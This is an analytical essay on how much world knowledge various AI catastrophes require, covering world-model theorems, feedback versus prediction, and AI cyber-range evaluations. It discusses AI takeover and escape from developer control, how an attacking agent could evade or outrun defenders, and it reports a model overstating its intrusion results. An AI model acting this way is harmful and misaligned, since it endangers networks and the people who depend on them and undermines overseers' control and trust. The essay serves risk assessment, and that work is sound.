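# Which AI catastrophe scenarios need an accurate global world model, and which need only a local one

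## What are global and local world models?

In AI research, a world model is what a system has learned about the effects of actions in different situations. Some systems store this knowledge explicitly, as a simulator they run before acting, while in others it is only implicit in their behavior. A local world model covers only the part of the world involved in a task, such as one computer network or one market. A global world model covers many interacting parts of the world, including people, institutions and states.

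The difference matters because the AI catastrophes that researchers fear seem to require very different amounts of knowledge about the world. An AI system would have to predict a great many things about people correctly to seize power over a state, whereas to wreck a computer network it may have to predict only how the network behaves, and it could see the result of each attempt within seconds. If so, a system with large gaps in its understanding of the world could still do enormous damage, and some catastrophes could become possible well before others.

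### Predicting what an action does

Researchers use the term "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and models of physical dynamics, among other things (Zhu 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). The sense that matters for catastrophe scenarios comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards.

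Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define that sense exactly in *General agents contain world models*. When an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), where P is called the transition function. A world model is any approximation of P whose error stays within some bound ε. If a stiff door opens with probability 0.9 when pushed, and the model predicts 0.8, the error for that state and action is 0.1.

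Much research concerns something weaker, a representation of the current state of things. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) deliberately defines the term this way and leaves the effects of actions to later work. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network contains a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it. Another is a network that an earlier team trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in that network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing it at zero made the network produce negative text, and fixing it at one made it produce positive text. The neuron therefore represents the reviewer's mood and affects the output, but it doesn't predict what would change that mood, such as a refund.

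Prediction without actions is also not enough. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn how events unfold by observing them, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to what the agent does. A system trained on years of security-camera footage could learn when the guard walks past, but if no window ever broke in that footage, the system would have little basis for predicting what the guard does when one breaks.

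Researchers also disagree about where to look for a world model. Li and colleagues look inside the network, and they would not say that a program had a model of tic-tac-toe if it only looked up each next position in a table. Richens and colleagues look at behaviour, and they prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model in their sense. The behavioural view is mostly the right one for judging danger, because a table that always gives the correct answer is as effective as understanding. The exception is a situation that the table does not contain. Li and colleagues note that the crucial question is often whether good performance carries over to new cases, and some catastrophe scenarios consist almost entirely of new cases.

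### Agents and feedback

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on its environment, for example by creating files or using the web, with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives a similar definition in its glossary. An agent repeatedly receives an observation, which often reveals only part of the environment's state, and then selects an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to select actions, and its world model predicts where those actions lead.

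The WebDreamer system shows how global and local world models can work together. A language model describes in words what each possible click on a web page would do, and the system then chooses one. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that WebDreamer did substantially better on tests of web tasks than agents that react without looking ahead.

Feedback is information from the environment about what an action did, received in time to change the next action. An error message that appears half a second after a command is feedback. Campaigners can learn whether their propaganda succeeded from an election result a year after they began, but by then it is too late to adjust the campaign. They could use weekly polls to adjust it, though polls measure something slightly different from the votes.

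### Breadth, accuracy and horizon

One world model can be better than another in breadth or in accuracy. Breadth is how much of the world the model covers, which in the notation above is the range of states and actions for which the error bound holds. Accuracy is how close the predictions are within that range, so a smaller ε means a more accurate model. Horizon is a property of the plan. It is the number of dependent steps, or the length of time, that the plan spans before anyone can tell whether it worked.

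A world model's breadth, its accuracy and the length of the plans it is used for can vary separately. A chess program's model has almost no breadth, but it predicts exactly how each move changes the board, and the program uses it to plan dozens of moves ahead. A well-read diplomat has a broad model of middling accuracy. A burglar who knows one brand of lock has a narrow, accurate model and uses it for a plan that takes about a minute.

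Richens and colleagues measure horizon by goal depth, the number of sub-goals that an agent must reach in sequence. They illustrate it with a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine itself or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair takes a fixed series of actions, each of which must have the right result before the next, so its depth is the number of actions. Finding the engineer is a single goal of depth one, even if the robot spends an hour searching the building. A plan can therefore have many sub-goals and take little time, or have few and take a long time.

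People most often confuse accuracy with horizon. Small errors add up over a long plan, so a model that is good enough for a short task can be useless for a long one. Suppose that a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, that the errors are independent, and that the agent cannot correct itself. A ten-step plan then goes as predicted about 60 per cent of the time, and a fifty-step plan about 8 per cent of the time. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the fifty-step plan goes as predicted about 60 per cent of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism, but *World Models* reports that the accuracy of world models built on language models does degrade substantially as they simulate further ahead.

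The length of an agent's goals also affects how much of its environment it must model. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with modest success rates or short goals can make do with a sparse model of the more common transitions, and may have learned nothing about rare ones. Longer goals and higher success rates require a more detailed model.

### A company network and a government

Suppose an AI agent has obtained a login on a company's computer. It can list the files in a folder, and if it tries to open a file that the account isn't allowed to read, the computer returns a standard error message. Commands work the same way at a hospital and at a shipping firm because both run the same few operating systems. The agent can therefore predict what its next command will return without knowing what the company does, who owns it or which country it is in.

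Developers already train systems for this kind of prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that takes the history of a session and the agent's next action and generates the text the environment would return. It covers seven domains, including the command line, the desktop and the Android phone interface. Some of these environments have an internal state that changes with each action, and the model has to track it. For example, after an agent deletes a file, the same listing command returns a shorter list.

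Even here, the local model leaves out things that can matter. A command may return exactly the text the agent expected and also raise an alert on a security analyst's screen, which the agent never sees. A perfect model of the command line would not predict whether the analyst notices the alert or what she does next.

An agent trying to bring down a government has to predict whether ministers resign or close ranks when a scandal breaks, whether the courts uphold an emergency decree, whether soldiers obey an order to clear a square, and whether the crowd there then scatters or doubles. Each of these depends on the others. Soldiers who expect the government to fall within days have less reason to obey it, ministers watch the soldiers when deciding whether to resign, and a court ruling can bring crowds into the streets. An agent with accurate models of the courts and the army could still fail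 if it had no model of how the army reacts to a ruling. The agent also gets little feedback, since a government falls only once and a failed attempt puts everyone on guard. The knowledge this plan requires is close to what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, a reasonably accurate model of the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans.

Local and global world models are the ends of a scale, and most tasks fall somewhere between them. A model might cover one program, a company's whole network, the company together with its staff and suppliers, or a national electricity market with its regulators and politicians. No person has an accurate model of the whole world, and even heads of government with large intelligence services misjudge neighbouring countries. People have nonetheless seized states without understanding, for example, how the tax office worked. As Zhu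 observes, a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, just as a model of the atmosphere captures what affects the weather. A plan against a government needs a model of the people and institutions whose reactions decide the outcome, which is very broad but much narrower than a model of the whole world.

Li and colleagues use "local world model" in a related but more technical sense, for a model that operates only in some subset of the possible states of the world. Their example is a language model whose internal activity tracked the situation in short stories about a small, constrained setting, with no evidence that it did anything similar for other text. They speculate that researchers can hope to find only such contextual models in general-purpose systems. If so, a chatbot that can discuss any subject may contain a patchwork of local models and no single global one.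 This conjecture about the inside of networks does not settle how well such a patchwork would serve an agent in practice. The example of the courts and the army suggests that much would depend on how well the local models fit together.

### What counts as a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for such a risk at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving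 expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

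Bengio and colleagues give no such number in their account of loss of control. They describe a range of outcomes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others consider such outcomes implausible.

Humanity is about eight orders of magnitude larger than a group of 50 people. An argument that a local model is enough for a catastrophe may therefore hold for the California threshold but not for extinction, and anyone who makes it should specify which they mean. Here, a catastrophe is any harm that reaches the California figures, and far larger, irreversible harms are marked as such. This definition omits the statute's other conditions, which set the limits of what companies must answer for, because they would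 exclude some of the scenarios that most need comparing. For example, they exclude the lawful activity of the federal government and any harm that builds up without a single incident.

### Six scenarios

| Scenario | What happens | Does California's definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | An AI system breaks into computer networks and disables them, or the machinery that they control | Yes, if the system acts without meaningful human oversight |
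| Financial | Automated systems set off or deepen a crash that spreads through markets and lenders | Only if the harm comes from conduct such as theft or a cyberattack |
| Biological | Someone uses AI to make or release a pathogen that causes mass illness | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help |
| Military escalation | AI systems that advise commanders or control weapons turn a crisis into a war, or a small war into a large one | Not where the use is lawful activity of the US federal government |
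| Gradual loss of control | People and institutions hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back | Hardly, since there is no single incident |
| Takeover | An AI system, or a group of them, gains lasting control over human societies against human wishes | Yes, where the system evades control and one incident causes enough harm |

Gradual loss of control and takeover can have similar outcomes, and some writers use one name for both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" both for people passively ceding control and for AI systems actively undermining it in pursuit of their own goals. The two should be treated separately because they require different things of the AI. In a takeover, an AI system has to overcome people who resist, so it presumably has to predict what they will do. People can give control away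 without any AI system having planned it.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish the two, and their section on loss of control covers only the active kind. They place cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, where a human supplies the aim and perhaps much of the world knowledge. Their assessment concentrates on frontier general-purpose AI and has no separate sections on financial crises or military escalation. The scenarios also overlap. An AI system might break into networks to copy itself beyond its developer's reach, and a cyberattack that needs only a local model would then be one step in an attempted takeover.

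## When can feedback replace an accurate model?

A person crossing a dark room with outstretched hands has no accurate model of where the furniture is, but usually reaches the door because each touch corrects the next step. An AI system with a poor model of the world might similarly do harm by making frequent corrections. Roboticists debated the limits of this method decades ago, and since 2025 several theorems have made parts of that debate precise.

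In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks claimed that the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent that keeps checking the world has little use for an internal copy of it. His earlier paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) explained that the world is always up to date and leaves nothing out, so the difficulty is sensing it "appropriately and often enough".

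Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots on this principle. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that could detect only whether something was near. The whole control program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates, which left no room for a map. The cars nevertheless wandered about, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects without hitting them. Their builders still used some knowledge about consequences, because they designed the circuits knowing that steering away from an obstacle prevents a collision. Brooks also used some internal representation. Another of his robots, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force that pushed it away from the obstacle. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later remark that critics often accused him of advocating no representation at all.

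Even these robots needed timely feedback. Tom and Jerry moved fast relative to their sensors' range, so the group had to add active braking. Most of the robots updated their control circuits every 0.04 seconds, and a mistake usually caused nothing worse than a bump.

Brooks expected the method to lead to far more ambitious machines, based on an argument from evolution. Single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and expert knowledge only in the last few hundred years, which suggested to him that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings. He considered the possibility that the invention of symbols sped up evolution, but rejected it because robots built around symbols performed worse than robots built his way. That comparison covered the mobile robots of the 1980s, so it is weak evidence about plans in which an early step determines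 whether much later steps can work.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and colleagues start from Brooks's claim and reach the opposite conclusion for general agents. An agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 45 per cent of the time. Theorem 1 concerns an agent that keeps to this standard for every goal up to depth *n*. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate of each transition probability P, and the error of that estimate is at most

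√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an action that works half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.75 for goals of depth 2. This is no constraint, because any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the truth. The bound falls to about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Greater depth can even make up for frequent failure. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate, but if it does so for goals of depth 501, its behaviour still contains a model that is accurate to 0.1.

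The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose that a stiff door opens with probability 0.9 when a robot pushes it. The robot must choose between two goals for its next fifty pushes: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot picks "more than 10" when *r* is 10 and "at most 49" when *r* is 49. It switches at *r* = 45, where the two goals are about equally likely, and 45 out of 50 is 0.9. The robot's choices therefore reveal the probability without anyone looking inside it. A less competent robot may switch at a slightly wrong point, which is why δ appears in the bound. More pushes give a finer estimate.

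The robot has to make this choice before it first pushes the door. Theorem 1 is therefore about what an agent must know in advance, whereas Tom and Jerry only had to respond to each sensor reading as it came. Richens and colleagues make the related point that an animal would need a world model if it had to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because a failure would kill it.

Their Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. Even an optimal myopic agent need not have learned the transition probabilities. Suppose it has two keys for a lock, one that works 90 per cent of the time and one that works 60 per cent. It picks the first, and it would do the same if the rates were 20 and 10 per cent, so nobody can deduce the rates from its choice. The agent does have to know which key is better and have the right lock in front of it.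 In a long plan, someone also has to choose the sequence of locks. A designer or human user could do that, or the agent could use its own model, but Theorem 2 doesn't show how to do it without any of these.

Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, giving some agents longer records than others. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the conditions of Theorem 1. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. The result therefore seems to hold for real agents, whose abilities are uneven, at least in an environment this small.

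### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 1 applies only to agents that are competent at many different goals. A program that can only break into one type of server may contain a world model, but the theorem doesn't imply that it does. The range of goals need not be enormous, though, because the proof uses only *n* goals of the kind offered to the robot at the door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) simplifies each goal to a choice between two sequences of events. For example, someone might ask the robot to aim either for the door to open 21 times in a row or for it to stay shut once. A perfect robot would choose the 21 openings, which have a probability of 0.109, over the door staying shut once, which has a probability of 0.1. If the choice were between 22 openings and the door staying shut once, it would choose the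 latter. These two answers place the probability that the door opens between about 0.897 and 0.901.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never acts at random. Cifuentes removed both assumptions. An agent that acts partly at random must have a failure rate below one half, because tossing a coin between two goals can achieve half of the best possible success rate and reveals nothing about what the agent knows. The guarantee is also weaker for such an agent. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the bound on the error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never acts at random.

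The extension to hidden states is odder because it holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that wandering at random is an optimal way to achieve these particular goals, so only the first decision requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looked alike would need no model. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent had to hurry. Real plans usually have deadlines, and the people or systems carrying them out judge success by what they can observe, so the extension covers fewer practical cases than its title suggests.

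The theorem leaves a larger gap for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 51 has an error bound of about 0.007, almost seven times the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The bound falls to the size of the probability only at a depth of about 2,200. Many events that matter in a catastrophe are rare, such as a backup system failing at the same moment as the main one or an army unit changing sides.

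Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the transition probabilities never change, so no action is irreversible. The robot can always walk back to the door and push again, and the proof depends on its doing so. The theorem therefore cannot show that a capable agent has learned what an irreversible action would do. An agent that can take such an action only once cannot learn much about it from experience either. It would have to infer the result from similar cases, as a surgeon does with a patient whose condition nobody has seen before.

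*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the result as holding in a fixed environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent in an unfamiliar environment needs more, based on comparing their theorem with earlier work by two of them on agents that adapt to changed environments. Suppose a warning light and a locked account always appear together. An agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, as long as nothing changes. If someone disconnects the light, an agent that believed the light caused the lock will expect the account to stay open. An agent needs to know about causes to adapt to changes like this, but not to pursue new goals in a familiar environment.

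Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and people still cite their theorem as proof that control requires understanding. Richens and colleagues reject that reading. They argue that the theorem shows only that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every situation. Their own Theorem 1 goes further and shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a model of its environment, but it leaves open whether the agent uses that information for planning.

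### Errors that do not change the choice

An agent with a single goal can evaluate its actions correctly using a model that is wrong about much else. Suppose that a courier wants to know how often a certain road gets her to the customer on time. Of her trips on that road, 30 per cent are dry and on time, 50 per cent are rainy and on time, and 20 per cent are late. A model that leaves out rain and predicts that 80 per cent of trips are dry and on time is badly wrong about the weather, but it correctly predicts how often she arrives on time. In reinforcement learning, two models are called value equivalent if they assign the same expected value to every action the agent is considering, even if they disagree about what will happen.

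The agent can often tolerate errors in the values as well, because it only has to rank its options correctly. If one action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, any model whose errors are smaller than 15 percentage points picks the better one. If the rates are 90 and 89 per cent, a slightly inaccurate model can easily pick the worse action, but this lowers the success rate by only one percentage point. In general, if the model's errors are at most ε, an agent choosing a single action does at most 2ε worse than the best choice.

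Later theorems support the same conclusion. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends the work of Richens and colleagues to agents that are competent on average and see only part of their environment. Such agents must have learned to distinguish situations that call for different bets, which the paper describes as a minimal, decision-relevant kind of world model. In the paper's example, an agent betting on an event at even odds needs to know only whether the event is more likely than not. An observer can recover the actual probability only by varying the odds and seeing when the agent switches its bet. Zhu similarly notes that developers may train a model to support good decisions as well as to make accurate predictions.

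Value equivalence is the best theoretical argument that a local world model can be enough. An agent that wants to disable a machine can ignore what the machine makes and who depends on it. However, what an agent can safely ignore depends on its goal and on how far ahead it must plan. A model might not distinguish a command that works unnoticed from one that works but alerts a security analyst. That model is value equivalent for an agent that needs one more second on the network, but it omits what matters most to an agent that needs another month. Longer plans usually make more facts relevant, including facts about people.

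### How errors grow with the length of a plan

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement-learning theory, bounds how much small errors at each step can add up over a plan. Suppose that in every state and for every action, the probability the model assigns to any set of outcomes is within ε of the true probability. For a plan of H steps, the model's predicted chance of success is then off by at most H × ε.

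With an error of 0.01 per step, the predicted chance of success is off by at most 0.1 for a ten-step plan and 0.5 for a fifty-step plan. At a hundred steps the bound reaches 1, so the lemma no longer guarantees anything. If the agent uses the model to choose among plans, its chance of success can fall short of the best plan's by up to twice these amounts, because the model may overestimate the chosen plan and underestimate the best one. When the agent collects a reward at every step, the possible error in the total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting state grow even faster.

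By the lemma, an accurate model is enough to plan well over many steps. Conversely, by Theorem 1, an agent that does well at goals with many steps must have acquired an accurate model. An agent that has to fix its entire plan in advance therefore needs an accurate model.

An agent that observes the result of each step can do better than the lemma's worst case. Zhu describes a standard engineering technique called model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes what happened and then plans again. Similarly, when a driver misses a turn, satellite navigation plans a new route from the car's current position, so it doesn't need to have predicted the mistake. Errors about the car's position don't accumulate, because each new reading replaces the previous estimate.

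Replanning cannot fix a first step that is both wrong and irreversible. If the navigation system sends a driver across a one-way bridge because it wrongly predicted what was on the far side, a perfect reading of the car's new position comes too late. The agent must also be able to interpret what it observes. Zhu points out that agents trained to imitate recorded behaviour can go wrong over long tasks, because their own small errors lead them into situations that the recordings hardly cover. Such an agent may receive feedback at every step without knowing how to use it.

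### A plan with twenty steps

Retries can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent judges each step correctly 90 per cent of the time. If it has one try at each step, the whole plan succeeds 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20). If it can see that a step has failed and can try up to three times, each step fails only when all three tries do, which happens once in a thousand cases, and the whole plan succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

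To have a 98 per cent chance of success with one try at each step, the agent would have to be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Two extra tries at each step therefore help as much as cutting the model's error rate to a hundredth. This result depends on several conditions, and the table gives the chance of success when each one fails in turn.

| Tries at each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
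|---|---|
| One | 12% |
| Up to three, with independent errors | 98% |
| Up to three, but half of the errors come from a false belief that the agent does not give up | 36% |
| Up to three, but one failure in five looks like a success | 64% |
| Up to three, but each failure has a 30% chance of ending the plan | 52% |
| Up to three at 15 of the steps, and only one at the other five | 58% |

Retries help only if the errors are independent or the agent learns from them. An agent that wrongly believes a password is correct gains nothing by typing it three times. In the third case, half of the errors are of this kind, so the plan would succeed only about 36 per cent of the time even with unlimited tries. An agent that learned from its first failure that its belief was false would do much better, by improving its model while it carried out the plan.

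In the fifth case, a failed try can end the plan, for example by locking an account, setting off an alarm or breaking the machine that the agent needs for the next step. Unlimited tries do not help here either. The chance of success stays at about 52 per cent, because an agent that keeps failing at a step is likely to end the plan before it gets the step right. Better judgement does help, since an agent that was right 95 per cent of the time at each try would have a 73 per cent chance of success.

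These figures are based on invented numbers, and the steps of a real plan would vary widely in difficulty. But they show that the same agent, with the same model, can be almost certain to succeed or likely to fail depending on how its environment responds to mistakes.

### The conditions for relying on feedback

A thief who tries every code on a four-digit combination lock is certain to open it, without knowing anything about the mechanism or the owner. How useful this method is depends on how fast the feedback comes. At one try per second, the 10,000 possible codes take less than three hours, but if the lock took a day to respond to each one, they would take 27 years. Richens and colleagues make the general point that an agent that cannot learn a good model beforehand must learn as it acts, and that the speed of its interaction with the environment limits how fast it can learn.

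The feedback also has to be informative. If the lock clicked whenever a single digit was right, the thief could find the digits one at a time in at most 40 tries. A lock that sometimes clicked for a wrong digit would be much harder to open, as in the fourth case in the table.

Feedback can replace an accurate model only when failures do little harm to whoever is trying and other people don't notice them. If a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong codes, a thief who guesses at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. The thief might do better by learning the owner's birthday, because many people choose codes that are easy to remember. With unlimited tries, the thief would need only a local model of the machine, but with three tries the thief needs a model of the owner. An alarm or an attentive guard has the same effect.

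The environment also has to stay stable. If the lock chose a new code after each try, crossing out old codes would be useless. People cause a more troublesome kind of instability because they respond to what the agent does. A bank that sees someone guessing codes will change its procedures, and the agent's experience of the old ones then becomes misleading. Such changes violate Theorem 1's assumption of constant probabilities, and they undermine Brooks's method if the opponent changes faster than the agent can sense.

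Finally, the plan must have no essential one-shot steps, meaning steps that the agent cannot retry after a failure because the failure is irreversible or alerts opponents. At such a step, the agent has to rely on prediction. The last case in the table shows how five of these steps affect a plan that is otherwise almost certain to succeed.

Software meets these conditions more often than the physical world does. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* and Brooks's other papers argued that AI research should be based on robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as an alternative, partly because experiments there cost little. Zhu points out that physical trial and error takes time and money and can cause damage, and that people often cannot return a real situation to its starting point.

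An agent can sometimes practise a one-shot step on a copy first. Zhu notes that simulators allow many attempts in parallel and a fresh start after each failure, though the skills may transfer badly when the simulator differs from the real environment. An attacker who knows which software a company runs can install the same software and practise until the attack works reliably on the copy, before making the one attempt that the company's network allows. The copy will lack the company's staff and their responses to anything unusual. A government cabinet or an army can't be copied this way, and simulating either would require an accurate model of the people in it.

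## How much must an AI know to do serious damage through computer networks?

Computer networks meet most of the conditions for relying on feedback, because machines respond immediately and a failed attempt usually wastes very little. But failures often attract attention. Large organisations log activity on their machines and employ security analysts to investigate anything unusual. An analyst who spots an intruder can lock the account, disconnect the machine and repair the weakness, so one clumsy attempt can end the whole attack.

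### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for one called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the route crosses four subnets (separate sections of the network). Experts planted the weaknesses in a deliberate sequence. The exercise doesn't test whether a model can break in, because the model starts with access to the network.

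In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that anyone can now download and run. It finished in 1 of 10 attempts. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

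Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview kept getting further as AISI raised the budget towards that limit. The model had the same training at every budget, so the gains came from more reasoning and more tries. This suggests that feedback replaced some of the knowledge the model would otherwise have needed.

The arithmetic of the twenty-step plan can also fit this result. A model that gets each step right two times in three would almost never complete 32 steps with one try at each. With up to three tries at each step, it would complete all 32 steps 30 per cent of the time, the rate Mythos Preview achieved.

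This calculation assumes that failed tries don't hurt the attacker's chances, which was true in The Last Ones. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would have set off an alert carried no penalty. If each failed try had a 10 per cent chance of alerting someone who then ended the attack, the same model would finish 9 per cent of the time. With a 30 per cent chance, it would finish less than 1 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, but AISI concluded that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

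### A network with no planted route

AISI then built harder networks, and in December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. This network has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way to break in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as simulating a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains and automated protection on its machines. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain.

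| Model | Simulated network | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. That model's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a true success rate of about 80 per cent could still succeed in twelve out of twelve attempts, but even that rate would be a large increase over GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded.

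According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They therefore needed general knowledge of how such systems work, but not an accurate model of this particular network at the start. They learned its details during the attack.

Like The Last Ones, Zero Energy was forgiving of mistakes. It had automated protection but no human or AI security team to respond to an intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of the network's security features for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials.

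### Avoiding the defenders or outrunning them

AISI's researchers, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, say that an attacker who wants to use these abilities in the real world would have to get into a network and then avoid or outpace any security team. Avoiding a security team and outpacing it require very different knowledge. To stay hidden for a month, an agent has to predict what analysts look at, what they consider normal and when they become suspicious. To finish before anyone reacts, it may need only a local model of the machines.

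Recent attacks seem to rely on speed. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers described what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found from incidents at government agencies and infrastructure operators that attackers with AI tools use the same tactics against the same weaknesses as before, but work faster and against more organisations. MeriTalk also cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

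Attacking many organisations also makes detection less of an obstacle. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success against each organisation and tries 300 of them independently, the chance of getting into at least one is 95 per cent. Detection ends the attack on one organisation, and the attacker moves on to the next. An attacker who needs access to one particular organisation cannot move on, so an alert can turn a step that could have been retried into one that must succeed the first time. Defenders can reduce the advantage of attacking many organisations by sharing warnings, because the attempts are then no longer independent.

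It is still unclear how well speed works against a competent security team. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade such a team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

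### Who chose the targets in 2025

Break-ins by AI were already happening when AISI ran these tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases.

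The human operators chose the target organisations and set the high-level goals, and the model split those goals into smaller tasks such as looking for weaknesses and testing credentials. The model carried out up to 90 per cent of the intrusion activity, according to eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*. Anthropic estimated that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each intrusion.

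This division of labour shows that Claude needed to understand little of the world. Deciding that a ministry has documents worth stealing, and that stealing them is worth the diplomatic risk, takes a broad model of states and their interests, which the operators already had. Claude also made mistakes in its own part of the work. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Because such failures look like successes, someone has to check the results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

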